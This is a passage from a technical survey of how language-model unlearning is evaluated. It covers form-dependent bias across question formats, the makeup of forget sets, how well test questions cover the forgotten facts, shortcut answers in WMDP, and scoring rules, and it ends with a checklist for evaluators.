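- Multiple-choice questions, which ask for the same knowledge as the blanks but take a letter as the answer.
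- Spelled-out questions, which ask for the same knowledge as the plain questions but require one character at a time, as in "B_a_c_h_m_a_n".

The last two formats test the same knowledge but change the tokens of the answer. A model normally writes "Bachman" with one or two tokens, and the forget set never contained the tokens for its separate letters.

The researchers trained each method on its usual format. They also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), the preference-training method from which NPO derives. Each DPO example contains a request for a biography, a refusal as the preferred reply and the actual biography as the dispreferred reply. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The first figure in each cell is the percentage drop on facts to forget, and the second is the percentage drop on facts to keep.

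| Method and forget set | Questions | Blanks | Multiple choice | Spelled-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning, question-answer pairs | 58 / 48 | 34 / 29 | 6 / 5 | 19 / 14 |
| DPO, refusals and biographies | 49 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 4 / 1 | 12 / 6 |
| Gradient ascent, running text | 42 / 8 | 49 / 21 | 20 / 8 | 15 / 4 |
| NPO, running text | 47 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 20 / 7 | 17 / 5 |

Ye and colleagues call this unevenness form-dependent bias. Rejection tuning worked best on questions, the format used in its training, and had almost no effect on multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO lowered the probability of the right answer about equally on questions and fill-in-the-blank items, but much less when the answer was a letter or a string of letters. The multiple-choice figure could fall by about 65 percent before reaching the chance level of 25 percent, so a drop of 20 percent is less than a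 third of the way to chance.

Rejection tuning lowered the probability by 58 percent on questions about the target, but also by 48 percent on questions about other people, so most of the effect was a general tendency to refuse questions. Gradient ascent lowered the probability less on questions about the target but was far more selective, with a gap of 34 points between the two groups of questions, compared with 10 for rejection tuning.

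The measured side effects also depended on the test format. Rejection tuning and DPO barely changed scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which both use multiple choice, but clearly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer. An evaluator who checks for damage with MMLU alone could therefore miss a model that refuses harmless questions.

On Mistral 7B, gradient ascent lowered the multiple-choice probability by only 3 percent and rejection tuning by 11 percent, the reverse of their order on Llama 3. But rejection tuning damaged the facts the model was meant to keep just as much. NPO lowered the probability of spelled-out answers by 80 percent for the targets and by 72 percent for everyone else, so the model had mainly lost the ability to spell out answers.

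### Separating the format from the method

Because the method changes along with the format, ORT can't show how much of this comes from the format itself. Measuring that would require applying the same method to the same facts in each format.

The DPO results on Llama 3 hint that teaching a refusal may matter more than whether the facts appear in question-answer pairs or in prose. DPO's dispreferred replies are biographies, much like the running text that gradient ascent and NPO train on, yet its drops follow the same order as those of rejection tuning, largest on questions and smallest on multiple choice. The pattern doesn't hold on Mistral, where DPO lowered the probability of spelled-out answers most.

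Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, compared formats within a method. They started from a version of the WMDP questions that they had filtered so that one question reveals little about another. GPT-4o turned the multiple-choice questions into plain sentences. The researchers then unlearned the material from Llama 3 8B with gradient difference and with RMU, using several kinds of forget set:

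- the plain sentences
- the multiple-choice questions themselves
- the multiple-choice questions with the loss on the answer only, for gradient difference alone
- text on related subjects that did not necessarily state the same facts

The strength of each run was chosen so that accuracy on other material fell by at most 5 percent. This makes the comparison fairer than many others, because no format could get better unlearning results just by being allowed to do more damage.

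Plain text gave the best balance across the methods. Gradient difference did best when training and testing both used multiple choice and the loss covered only the answer. With the related text, RMU did better than gradient difference. Deeb and Roger suggest that RMU's forgetting spreads further beyond its training examples. This fits RMU's success with proxy corpora but not its failure on reversed questions about the Challenger disaster.

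The result for gradient difference is good evidence that format matters even when the method stays the same. But every test was multiple choice, so the experiment can't distinguish a format that works better in general from one that merely matched the test. Testing each forget set in each format would settle this. The differences would also have to be fairly large to be meaningful, because the reported accuracies are uncertain by up to 5.5 percentage points.

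A further experiment changed only which tokens carry the loss. For sentences such as one about the founding year of the World Health Organization, the researchers applied the loss either to the whole sentence or to the year alone. The choice made no significant difference, either with gradient difference or with a method that trains the model on false versions of each fact. These sentences are short, though, so the year has far more weight in them than it would in a page of prose. Yüce and colleagues also gained little from perfect token labels until they combined them with a loss that stops at a certain point.

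Deeb and Roger found that all the methods they tested mostly hid pretrained knowledge instead of removing it, so low accuracy did not mean that the facts were gone.

### An early test with invented authors

Researchers had begun to vary the test format before ORT. Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, rewrote TOFU's question-answer pairs as multiple-choice questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, analogies, odd-one-out puzzles and reading-comprehension exercises. The models learned and unlearned the facts as question-answer pairs, so only the test format changed.

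The comparison includes a model that never learned about the authors. The scores below are for Llama 2 7B on 200 facts to forget, after 24 steps of gradient difference. The last column shows how much of the gain from learning the facts remained after unlearning. The scores are ROUGE for questions, length-normalized probability for blanks, and accuracy for the rest.

| Test | Never taught | Taught | Unlearned | Gain left |
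|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.403 | 0.926 | 0.402 | 0% |
| Blanks | 0.0032 | 0.0181 | 0.0154 | 82% |
| Multiple choice, four options | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.595 | 8% |
| Multiple choice, two options | 0.720 | 0.810 | 0.755 | 39% |
| Analogies | 0.370 | 0.405 | 0.370 | 0% |

On questions, the model had returned exactly to the level of one never trained on these authors, but on blanks it kept most of what it had learned. The probabilities for the blanks are tiny, so this is weak evidence by itself, but the smaller Phi-1.5 model showed a similar pattern at higher, more meaningful probabilities. After 18 unlearning steps, it had kept 3 percent of its gain on questions and 56 percent of its gain on blanks. Its probability on blanks had risen from 0.057 to 0.220 with learning and fallen only to 0.149 with unlearning.

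The blanks come at the end of the original answers. One prompt contains the question about Hina Ameen's universities, followed by the answer up to "Ph.D. in Geology at". The unlearned Llama model correctly completed it with "the University of Cambridge". When asked only the question, it produced a garbled sentence that ended by repeating the word "love". A model that has to write the whole answer can go wrong in the first few words and never reach the fact. Supplying those words lets it skip the part of the answer that unlearning damaged most.

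Unlearning was not very selective. By the same step, Llama 2 had lost 95 percent of its gain on questions about the authors it was supposed to remember, and it had largely stopped answering questions about any of the authors.

The multiple-choice and puzzle results are not very informative. A model not trained on facts about the authors chose the right one of four options 59 percent of the time, so learning could add only six points, or 12 questions out of 200. Phi-1.5 was more accurate before learning the facts (0.680) than after (0.645). In the odd-one-out puzzles, Llama's accuracy stayed between 0.205 and 0.225 throughout, below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

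In the comprehension exercises, the model received a passage about the author together with the question. The answer is in the prompt, so unlearning should not affect the model's performance. After 30 steps of gradient difference, however, the ROUGE score fell from 0.57 to 0.17 on authors to forget and from 0.57 to 0.26 on authors to keep. This test is useful even when every other format shows complete forgetting, because a company that unlearns a customer's details may still need its chatbot to summarize a letter from that customer.

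### Unlearning with multiple choice alone

Training a model on the answer letters of multiple-choice questions can also change its answers to open questions, even though the scientific-claims study often found little transfer between different questions about the same claim. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) proposes DF-MCQ, a method that trains only on multiple-choice questions. For each person to forget, the target model writes 20 passages, and a language model turns them into 300 to 400 questions with answer options. Training pushes the target model towards giving every letter the same probability, so the questions don't need an answer key. On questions about 100 other people, training keeps the letter probabilities close to their original values.

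The researchers compared it with WHP+, an improved version of the Who's Harry Potter method. WHP+ generates passages about unrelated people, puts the target's name into them, and trains the model on the result, so its forget set is running text full of false claims. The table shows averages, in percent, over five pairs of people for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Before | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
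| Open questions: overlap with the true answer | 53.0 | 21.0 | 10.7 |
| Open questions: refusals | 0.0 | 9.2 | 92.7 |
| "Yes" when asked if the true answer is right | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.6 |
| "Yes" when asked if a false answer is right | 47.7 | 100.0 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, five options: accuracy | 74.3 | 36.7 | 18.9 |
| Related facts to keep, open questions: overlap | 59.6 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Related facts to keep, multiple choice: accuracy | 76.7 | 73.1 | 63.2 |

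DF-MCQ does not train the model on open questions or refusals, yet the model afterwards refused 93 percent of open questions about the targets. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 88 percent. Sun and colleagues take these refusals as a sign that DF-MCQ removes knowledge, whereas WHP+ obscures it with false information.

The transfer was partly a result of tuning. After each round of training, the researchers prompted the model for a passage about the target, and they adjusted the learning rate until it responded that it had no information. The refusals on open questions therefore show that multiple-choice training can produce this behavior when someone tunes for it, but not that it would do so by default. The forget set also contained hundreds of questions about each person, so the model may have learned to treat the name itself as unknown.

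The yes-or-no questions show why an evaluator should include false answers. After WHP+, the model said "yes" to every answer, true or false, so its replies carried no information. With only true answers in the test, WHP+ would have seemed to remove nothing. After DF-MCQ, the model said "yes" to true answers 12 percentage points more often than to false ones, but the test had only 23 true answers, so that gap could easily be chance.

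With WHP+, multiple-choice accuracy stayed well above the 20 percent expected from guessing, and for one pair of people it rose from 49 to 72 percent after unlearning. An evaluator who looked only at the model's wrong answers to open questions would have missed this.

DF-MCQ's damage to other knowledge appeared mainly in the format used for training. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related facts fell by more than 13 points, while the score on open questions about such facts rose slightly. Evaluators therefore need to use the training format as well as others when they test facts the model should retain.

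### Putting several formats into the forget set

The most direct remedy is to unlearn each fact in several formats. For Orlund's move, the forget set could contain the ferry passage, direct and reverse questions, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, and a multiple-choice question with its options shuffled. Each format adds probabilities to the loss that the others leave out.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* provides the best evidence for this approach, since most methods made models forget more with its mix of direct and reverse questions than with the older set of direct ones. A third of the versions of each question have a blank to fill in. On the older set, a test limited to direct questions would have missed how much the model still knew after unlearning with RMU. It revealed 4 percent of the facts in answer to direct questions, but 80 percent once the test included indirect ones. With gradient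 difference and NPO, the share revealed rose by only 12 points.

The paper also introduces a method, JensUn++, that trains the model to refuse even when its response already contains the beginning of the old answer. Half of the training responses start with the refusal. The others start with part of the old answer, more often a short part than a long one, and then give the refusal. In the Orlund example, the model would learn to continue "She moved it to" with "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

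Without these partial answers, a three-billion-parameter Llama model still revealed 48 percent of the facts about the Challenger disaster in answer to at least one test question, compared with none when they were included. The training loss fell almost to zero in both cases, so a builder would not have noticed the difference from the loss.

The researchers then had the same model unlearn all four of the paper's topics, one after another. Before unlearning, the model revealed 95 percent of the facts in response to at least one test question. Afterwards it revealed 3 percent with JensUn++, 29 percent with NPO and 38 percent with gradient difference. With JensUn++, accuracy on the facts it was meant to keep fell only from 53.2 to 51.6 percent. Training didn't include questions in French or Spanish, role-playing or other tricks, yet these raised the share of facts revealed by at most two points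 with any method. The main question types did not include multiple choice, so these results don't cover the format in which ORT found the least forgetting.

A better unlearning method can make up for some formats missing from the forget set. After training on the older set with JensUn++, the model revealed one of the 25 Challenger facts, and only in response to a reversed question. After training on the same set with NPO, it revealed 24. Mixing formats helped NPO a great deal, but JensUn++ had little room to improve.

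### Documents and questions together

*LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) combines documents with question-answer pairs in one benchmark. It has 1,387 short documents, half to forget and half to keep. They include invented stories, invented biographies with details such as fake social security numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. The researchers turned these documents into 4,394 examples that require the model either to complete the text or to answer a question about its content.

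The standard methods did not forget selectively, even with both formats in the data. With the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, gradient ascent, gradient difference, and gradient ascent with a constraint on the retain set all drove completion and question scores to zero, both on the documents to forget and on those to keep. Gradient difference later recovered some of the material to keep. Scores also fell under NPO, but more slowly.

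*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that used the same data. The organizers ran each team's code on forget and retain sets that the team had not seen. They used a harmonic mean to combine 12 memorization scores, one for each combination of three kinds of document, two kinds of test and the two sets. A single low score reduces this mean sharply. If 11 scores are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.83 but the harmonic mean is 0.54. A team therefore couldn't make up for failing to forget the answers to questions by forgetting the text very well.

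| Team and approach | Memorization | Membership | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA, gradient difference with many retain examples | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 |
| ZJUKLAB, merging two unlearned models | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 |
| YNU, gradient difference with random labels | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus, RMU on three layers | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 |
| SHA256, gradient difference on the first five layers | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 |

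Higher is better in every column. ZJUKLAB's 0.944 means that each of its 12 scores was at least 0.58, so a model can forget both the text and the answers from some documents while retaining both for others. SHA256 scored higher, but the organizers disqualified it because its model's general knowledge had fallen too far.

The membership score is another measure of privacy leakage, based on the model's loss. It is 1 when an attacker does no better than guessing which texts were in the training data and 0 when the attacker identifies them perfectly. Ramakrishna and colleagues read ZJUKLAB's low score as a sign of incomplete removal, but the score would be just as low if the model gave the forgotten texts such a low probability that they stood out. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the team's own paper, warns that membership scores and ROUGE are not enough to judge unlearning.

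The contest doesn't show that mixing formats helped, because no one ran the same methods on documents alone or on questions alone. The tests also used the same two formats as the data. The retain scores apparently came from the private retain set, which the methods also trained on, so some of the success may be due to relearning those examples.

### Redirecting the name

Ye and colleagues argue that there will always be another format, but that every question about Stephen King makes the model recognize Stephen King. Their method, rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), instead changes what the model does after it recognizes the name. It needs only a few sentences that contain the name, not a forget set.

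ROCR edits one layer of the model, in a block that multiplies an activation vector $k$ by a matrix $W$. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads five sentences containing "Stephen King". The average activation at the end of the name is $k_f$, and the average hidden state there is $h_f$.
2. The model reads sentences about a substitute, such as Donald Trump, which give an average hidden state $h_t$. The block's output should change by $R = h_t - h_f$.
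3. The method adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ that makes this change for King and as little change as possible for anything else.

To protect other knowledge, the researchers collect activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries and compute a matrix $P$ that keeps only the directions these activations leave unused. Their formula for the edit simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{R\,k_f^{\top}P}{1+s}, \qquad s = k_f^{\top}P\,k_f$$

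For King's own activation, the output moves by $\frac{s}{1+s}R$, which is 90 percent of the way to the substitute if $s$ is 9 and halfway if $s$ is 1. For an activation that lies entirely in the protected directions, $Pk = 0$ and the output does not change. The protection weakens the edit when King's activation consists mostly of directions that ordinary text also uses, because $s is then small. The edit can also affect another name whose activation shares the unprotected directions with King's.

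These are the results on ORT, again as percentage drops on facts to forget and facts to keep:

| Model | Questions | Blanks | Multiple choice | Spelled-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71 / 3 | 60 / 8 | 24 / 3 | 29 / 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 59 / 7 | 45 / 6 | 19 / 2 | 22 / −3 |

On Llama 3, ROCR produced the largest drop on the targets in every format and the smallest drop on other people in all but one. It took 21 seconds per person, compared with about eight minutes for gradient ascent and 40 minutes for DPO. Collecting the Wikipedia activations takes longer, but a developer has to do it only once per model.

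ROCR's effect still depends heavily on the test format. The drop on questions was almost three times the drop on multiple choice, and Llama 3 still assigned the correct letter a probability of 54 percent. Spelled-out answers kept about 71 percent of their original probability. On Mistral, NPO suppressed fill-in-the-blank answers more (55 percent), but it did much more damage to facts about other people.

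One variant of ROCR redirects the name to a vector that makes the model refuse, rather than to another person. It did best on questions, but its results varied more between formats than those of ordinary ROCR. Since the edit was otherwise the same, aiming for a refusal may itself make forgetting depend on the format.

Using a substitute can also lead the model to make false statements about a real person. After Stephen King's name was redirected to Trump, the model gave *The Art of the Deal* as King's first published novel and said that King's family had settled in Queens. These answers hide the original facts, and the researchers consider them natural, but someone who asked a company to remove her from its chatbot would hardly want it to attribute details of another person's life to her. Redirecting the name to random noise avoids choosing a substitute, but it suppressed the facts slightly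 less.

Redirecting the whole person is also too broad when a developer wants the model to forget one fact, such as Orlund's move, but not her research. No single name covers a field such as biosecurity. ROCR acts where the model reads the name, and the published examples of its test questions all contain it. "Who wrote *Carrie*?" doesn't contain King's name, so the model may well still answer "Stephen King".

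## Checking that the test questions match the forget set

ORT and similar benchmarks test one fact in several formats. A test can also mislead if its questions don't cover the same facts as the forget set. Suppose a builder trains a model to unlearn the ferry passage about Tessa Orlund. If the questions are about her sponges, which the passage never mentions, the model may answer correctly even though unlearning worked. If the only question is about the year of the move, the model may seem to have forgotten the passage when it can still answer questions about the trawler and the telephone.

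### How much of the forget set a test covers

MUSE tests each of its two collections with 100 questions that GPT-4o wrote from random excerpts. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the text these questions cover. They used a model called REBEL to extract facts from the text as triplets, and counted a fact as covered if both of its entities matched those in a MUSE question.

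| Collection | Facts in the forget set | Covered | Facts not also in the retain set | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 24,763 | 193 (0.8%) | 16,912 | 102 (0.6%) |
| Books | 41,123 | 2,922 (7.1%) | 27,254 | 473 (1.7%) |

Jiang and colleagues note that these figures are probably too high, because a question can mention two entities without asking how they are related. A question that mentions Harry and Ron would count as covering every extracted fact about the two of them. The Books figure implies that each question covers 29 facts. If each question tests only one fact, coverage is about 0.4 percent for News and 0.2 percent for Books.

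Even with low coverage, a random sample of 100 questions can estimate the share of facts that a model still knows to within about ten percentage points. (MUSE's sample isn't perfectly random, because GPT-4o chose which fact in each excerpt to ask about and probably favored prominent ones.) But a small sample can't show that every fact is gone. A model that fails all 100 questions could still know up to 3 percent of the facts, at 95 percent confidence. For the news articles, that is more than 700 facts, which a publisher might accept but a person whose address is among them would not.

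To build a fuller test, Jiang and colleagues developed a system called LUCID, which works in three steps:

1. It extracts triplets from both the forget set and the retain set, after working out which person or thing each pronoun refers to.
2. It deletes every triplet from the forget list that also appears in the retain list.
3. It gives each remaining triplet and its source passage to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which writes about four questions on that fact.

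This produced 69,609 questions for News and 111,855 for Books. In a manual check of 100 passages from each collection, the extracted facts scored 0.76 for accuracy on News and 0.61 on Books, where REBEL had to extract them from narrative prose. The answers were more accurate, at 0.91 and 0.84, presumably because DeepSeek-V3 had the source passage and could correct a bad triplet. About one answer in six on Books still doesn't match the text, and a model marked wrong on such a question hasn't necessarily forgotten anything.

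Jiang and colleagues report that, before unlearning, LUCID found 142 times as many memorized answers in the News model as MUSE did. But LUCID has roughly 700 times as many questions, so percentages are more informative than counts. The table shows the percentage of questions that the News model answered correctly under two scoring rules. One requires the response to contain every word of the reference answer. The other compares their meanings using an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another.

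| Model | MUSE: all words | MUSE: meaning | LUCID: all words | LUCID: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33 | 19 | 6.7 | 33.9 |
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the target model on retain text | 18 | 3 | 5.3 | 31.1 |
| NPO, kept close to the target model on retain text | 19 | 6 | 5.4 | 31.0 |

When answers are judged by meaning, gradient ascent removed most of the correct answers to MUSE's questions but only 8 percent of the correct answers to LUCID's. This result is more worrying than the 142-fold increase, but it may not mean that the model still remembers a third of the articles. The paper gives no results for a model retrained without the articles, so we don't know how many of these questions such a model could answer.

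### Facts that should survive

About a third of the facts that LUCID extracted from each forget set also appeared in the retain set. A retrained model would learn these facts from the retain set, so it is not an unlearning failure if an unlearned model can still state them.

Leaving shared facts in the test made unlearning look less successful than it was. On News, the full test had 126,224 questions, and the model unlearned with gradient ascent answered 13,298 of them with every word of the reference. After the researchers removed the shared facts, it answered 3,702 of 69,609 that way. These counts imply that it did so for about 17 percent of the questions on shared facts and 5 percent of the others. Shared facts also raised the average ROUGE score on the forget questions by 20 to 26 percent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that shared facts lead evaluators to overestimate unlearning, but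 higher scores on the forget questions would lead evaluators to underestimate it.

Removing the shared facts also reduced MUSE's coverage of Books from 2,922 facts to 473. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that many of MUSE's questions test knowledge the model should keep. That is plausible, since the retain set for Books comes from a fan wiki about the same novels. But the figures are counts of facts, not questions, and a few questions about the main characters could account for most of the drop.

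LUCID treats two facts as the same only if their triplets match exactly. If the forget set yields (Orlund, moved to, Hask) and the retain set yields (Orlund, relocated to, Hask), the fact stays in the test even though the retain set also contains it. LUCID can also wrongly remove a fact when identical triplets describe different events, such as two separate visits to the island.

LUCID also compares the forget set only with the retain set, not with all of the pretraining data. In one of the paper's examples, a model's answer after unlearning correctly gives 1472 as the year the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland. The model could have learned this from an encyclopedia before it trained on any BBC article. In that case, removing the BBC article from the training data would not have changed the answer.

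### Questions about things the forget set never contained

WMDP has a different problem, because its forget sets are proxy corpora that may not contain the answers to its questions. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) examined this in *SHRED* after their unlearning method had little effect on the cybersecurity questions. The method suppresses the least predictable tokens in the forget set, so it can directly target an answer only if the answer appears there.

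For each question, they searched the corpus for the words of at least seven characters in the correct answer. At least one of these words appeared in the corpus for 92.9 percent of the 1,273 biology questions and 46.1 percent of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

Many of these matches are coincidences. Hu and colleagues examined five of the cybersecurity matches and found that only one was genuine. Its question was about a command in a hacking tool, and the corpus shows the same command with a different setting. In the other four, the corpus used the matching word in an unrelated way. For example, an answer about special characters in passwords matched a document on graphics memory that contains the word "specially". An answer about where to place a security check in a computer's memory matched a document on detecting virtual machines because both contain the word "address".

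From these five cases, Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpus teaches the answers to 10 to 15 percent of the cybersecurity questions. Five cases are far too few to support this. With one genuine match in five, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of genuine matches runs from 0.5 to 72 percent, so the corpus could cover between almost none and a third of the questions. The 46.1 percent that the paper treats as an upper limit is not a firm one either, because the search can't match answers made up of short words or numbers.

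The 92.9 percent for biology may be just as inflated. Hu and colleagues did not inspect any of those matches, and words like "protein" and "vaccine" are bound to appear somewhere in thousands of biology papers.

Coverage limits how far accuracy can fall if a model forgets only what the corpus contains. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of the questions correctly, whether or not the corpus covers them. Unlearning then reduces accuracy on the covered 46 percent to the chance level of 25 percent and leaves the rest alone. The new accuracy is

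$$0.46 \times 25 + 0.54 \times 60 = 43.9$$

If accuracy falls to 25 percent instead, the model must also have become worse at questions that the corpus does not cover. We can turn the calculation around to find the share $c$ of questions that must have dropped to chance:

$$c = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - 25}$$

In Li and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0 to 28.2 percent, which gives a $c$ of 83 percent. SHRED lowered the same model's accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, which gives a $c$ of 16 to 26 percent if the model started at the same accuracy. RMU's effect therefore extends well beyond the answers in the corpus, even if all the keyword matches were genuine. This calculation assumes that the model knew covered and uncovered questions equally well before unlearning.

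Whether forgetting should spread this way depends on the request. According to Hu and colleagues, WMDP rests on the assumption that models learned the tested knowledge from its corpora, but Li and colleagues wanted the forgetting to spread beyond those corpora. A low score is therefore evidence that the model can no longer answer questions about cybersecurity, but not that unlearning removed the content of particular documents.

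### What a model can score without the knowledge

Even when every question matches the forget set, chance level may be the wrong target, because people who write multiple-choice questions often give the answer away. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option answers 46 percent of WMDP's biology questions correctly. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that options such as "All of the above" are correct most of the time. That paper also tested a small Gemma model on 172 questions that it answered correctly in every possible order of the options. The model still got 39 right in every order when the prompt left out the question.

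O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the options without the questions. All three chose the correct option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32 percent. The researchers call these shortcut questions and recommend testing on the other 868.

They also trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. A model trained without this text is close to the retrained model that WMDP otherwise lacks. These are the percentages of correct answers for the unfiltered model and one of the filtered ones:

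| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Filtered | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The filtered model had seen little of the relevant text but still answered 41 percent of the questions correctly. If unlearning reduced the unfiltered model's score to 25 percent, that model would score well below one that had never learned the material. Some of the filtered model's correct answers may reflect real knowledge, since a filter can miss documents and general biology helps with some questions.

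Invented facts don't solve this problem. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned the facts about TOFU's fictional authors into 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Training a small model on up to 500 of these questions also improved its accuracy on questions about authors it had not been trained on. The model probably learned patterns in how the questions and options were written.

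### How the scoring rule changes the result

Feng and colleagues describe two common ways to score a multiple-choice question. Letter scoring shows the model the question $q$ with its four options and takes the most probable letter:

$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p(\ell \mid q, \text{options})$$

Text scoring leaves out the options and computes the average log probability per token of each answer $a_i$:

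$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a_i} \frac{1}{|a_i|} \log p(a_i \mid q)$$

Suppose the correct option for the year of Orlund's move is "B. 1987". After unlearning, the model gives B a probability of 0.004, each of the other letters 0.001, and a line break 0.6. Letter scoring counts this as correct because B is more probable than the other letters, although the model would almost never write B. A stricter rule, which requires the correct letter to be more probable than every other token, counts it as wrong. Text scoring could count it as correct or wrong, since it doesn't use the letters.

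These differences can reverse a conclusion about whether knowledge survived unlearning. Feng and colleagues tested a prompt designed to recover unlearned biology knowledge. With this prompt, the model answered 53.9 percent of the WMDP questions correctly under letter scoring, but only 26.3 percent when it had to write the answers itself.

The scoring rule can also change which unlearning method looks better. Feng and colleagues took the first 100 questions on each WMDP subject and measured how often a short added text could make a model give the right answer. When the correct letter only had to be more probable than the other answer letters, RMU and NPO each reduced this success rate slightly. When it had to be the most probable token overall, both reduced the rate sharply. When the model had to write the answer, RMU still reduced the rate on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise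 it above that of the original model.

O'Brien and colleagues also applied text scoring to the filtered models trained from scratch, using 1,076 biology questions that make sense without their options. The models scored at chance. Much of what looked like knowledge under letter scoring may therefore have come from comparing the options.

The answer options also affect what a test can show. *Leak@k* (2025) reports adding a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biology questions and scoring the options by their text. The original model chose it 12.4 percent of the time, the RMU model 62.5 percent and the NPO model 94.2 percent. In the usual four-option test, these models have to pick an answer, so an evaluator can't tell whether they guessed or remembered it. But choosing the fifth option does not prove that a model recognizes its own ignorance, because NPO may have made technical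 language so improbable that an ordinary English sentence scores higher.

### Multiple choice against open answers

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared 12 unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, using both multiple choice and open answers. An entailment model judged whether each open answer implied the correct one. These are the percentages for Llama 3 8B with some of the methods, including results from a second judge, GPT-4o-mini:

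| Model | Correct open answers, entailment model | Correct open answers, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70 | 62 |
| NPO | 2 | 1 |
| RMU | 16 | 12 |
| DPO | 24 | 25 |
| ELM | 38 | 31 |

NPO and RMU had similar multiple-choice accuracies, 28 and 27 percent, but the RMU model still answered about one open question in six correctly. The multiple-choice results alone would have suggested that both methods had removed the knowledge.

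NPO's 2 percent may not be a better result, because a model that writes gibberish fails every open question even if the knowledge is still in its weights. In one example, the NPO model answered a question about virus genomes by repeating a meaningless fragment. Fan and colleagues also compared the models' raw scores for the four answer letters. NPO had lowered all four to similarly low values, while RMU had mostly changed their order.

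The damage was easier to see when the researchers repeated the comparison on Qwen 2.5 14B. After unlearning with NPO, the model scored 72 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU but 0 percent on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems that require written solutions. After unlearning with RMU, it scored 76 percent on MMLU and 90 percent on GSM8K. Fan and colleagues conclude that multiple choice can overstate unlearning. Open answers can too, unless the evaluator confirms that the model still writes sensible answers to unrelated questions.

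Open answers also need a scoring rule that checks the fact itself, since ROUGE-L can score a full sentence with the wrong year far higher than the correct answer "1987". *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes checking whether a response contains the names and numbers that are in the reference answer but not in the question. If the question already mentions Hask, only the year counts, so the sentence with the wrong year scores 0 and "1987" scores 1.

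### A checking procedure

An evaluator can catch most of these problems before comparing any unlearning methods. Several of the checks below come from *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026), which studies models that process images as well as text. The checks also apply to language models, though the paper's numerical results may not.

1. **Trace each question to a passage.** A word search can find candidates, but a person or a language model has to confirm that the passage really gives the answer. Report separate scores for questions that the forget set answers and questions that it doesn't. It also helps to list the facts in the forget set that no question covers.
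2. **Confirm that the target model knew the answer.** Khan and colleagues require the target model to answer at least 15 percentage points more of the forget questions than the retrained model does. One benchmark failed this check because the target model answered only 18.9 percent and the retrained model 6.2 percent. With 100 questions, a gap that small leaves too little room to rank unlearning methods. If a model can pick the right option without seeing the question, drop the question or rewrite its options.
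3. **Remove facts that should survive.** Search the retain set for the same fact in other words as well as for exact copies. Khan and colleagues found that a popular image benchmark has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split put copies of about half the forget questions into the retain set. Some cases require a decision instead of a search. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* argues that unlearning is ill-defined without a detailed boundary between what to forget and what to keep.
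4. **Try the scoring rule on wrong answers.** Khan and colleagues tested a lenient rule that accepts any response containing the correct letter. When the prompt didn't list the options, an untrained model scored 87 percent with the correct letters and 84 percent with deliberately wrong ones. The same rule shrank the gap between the target and retrained models from 18 points to 4, which would have hidden most of the memorization.
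5. **Compare with a retrained model where one exists.** The retrained models in Khan and colleagues' main tests still answered 77 to 82 percent of the forget questions, so an unlearned model that scored 25 percent would have lost far more than the forget set taught it. Include the target model as well, to see how far unlearning moved the score. If there is no retrained model, a similar model that finished training before the material appeared can give a rough idea of how many questions are answerable without it.
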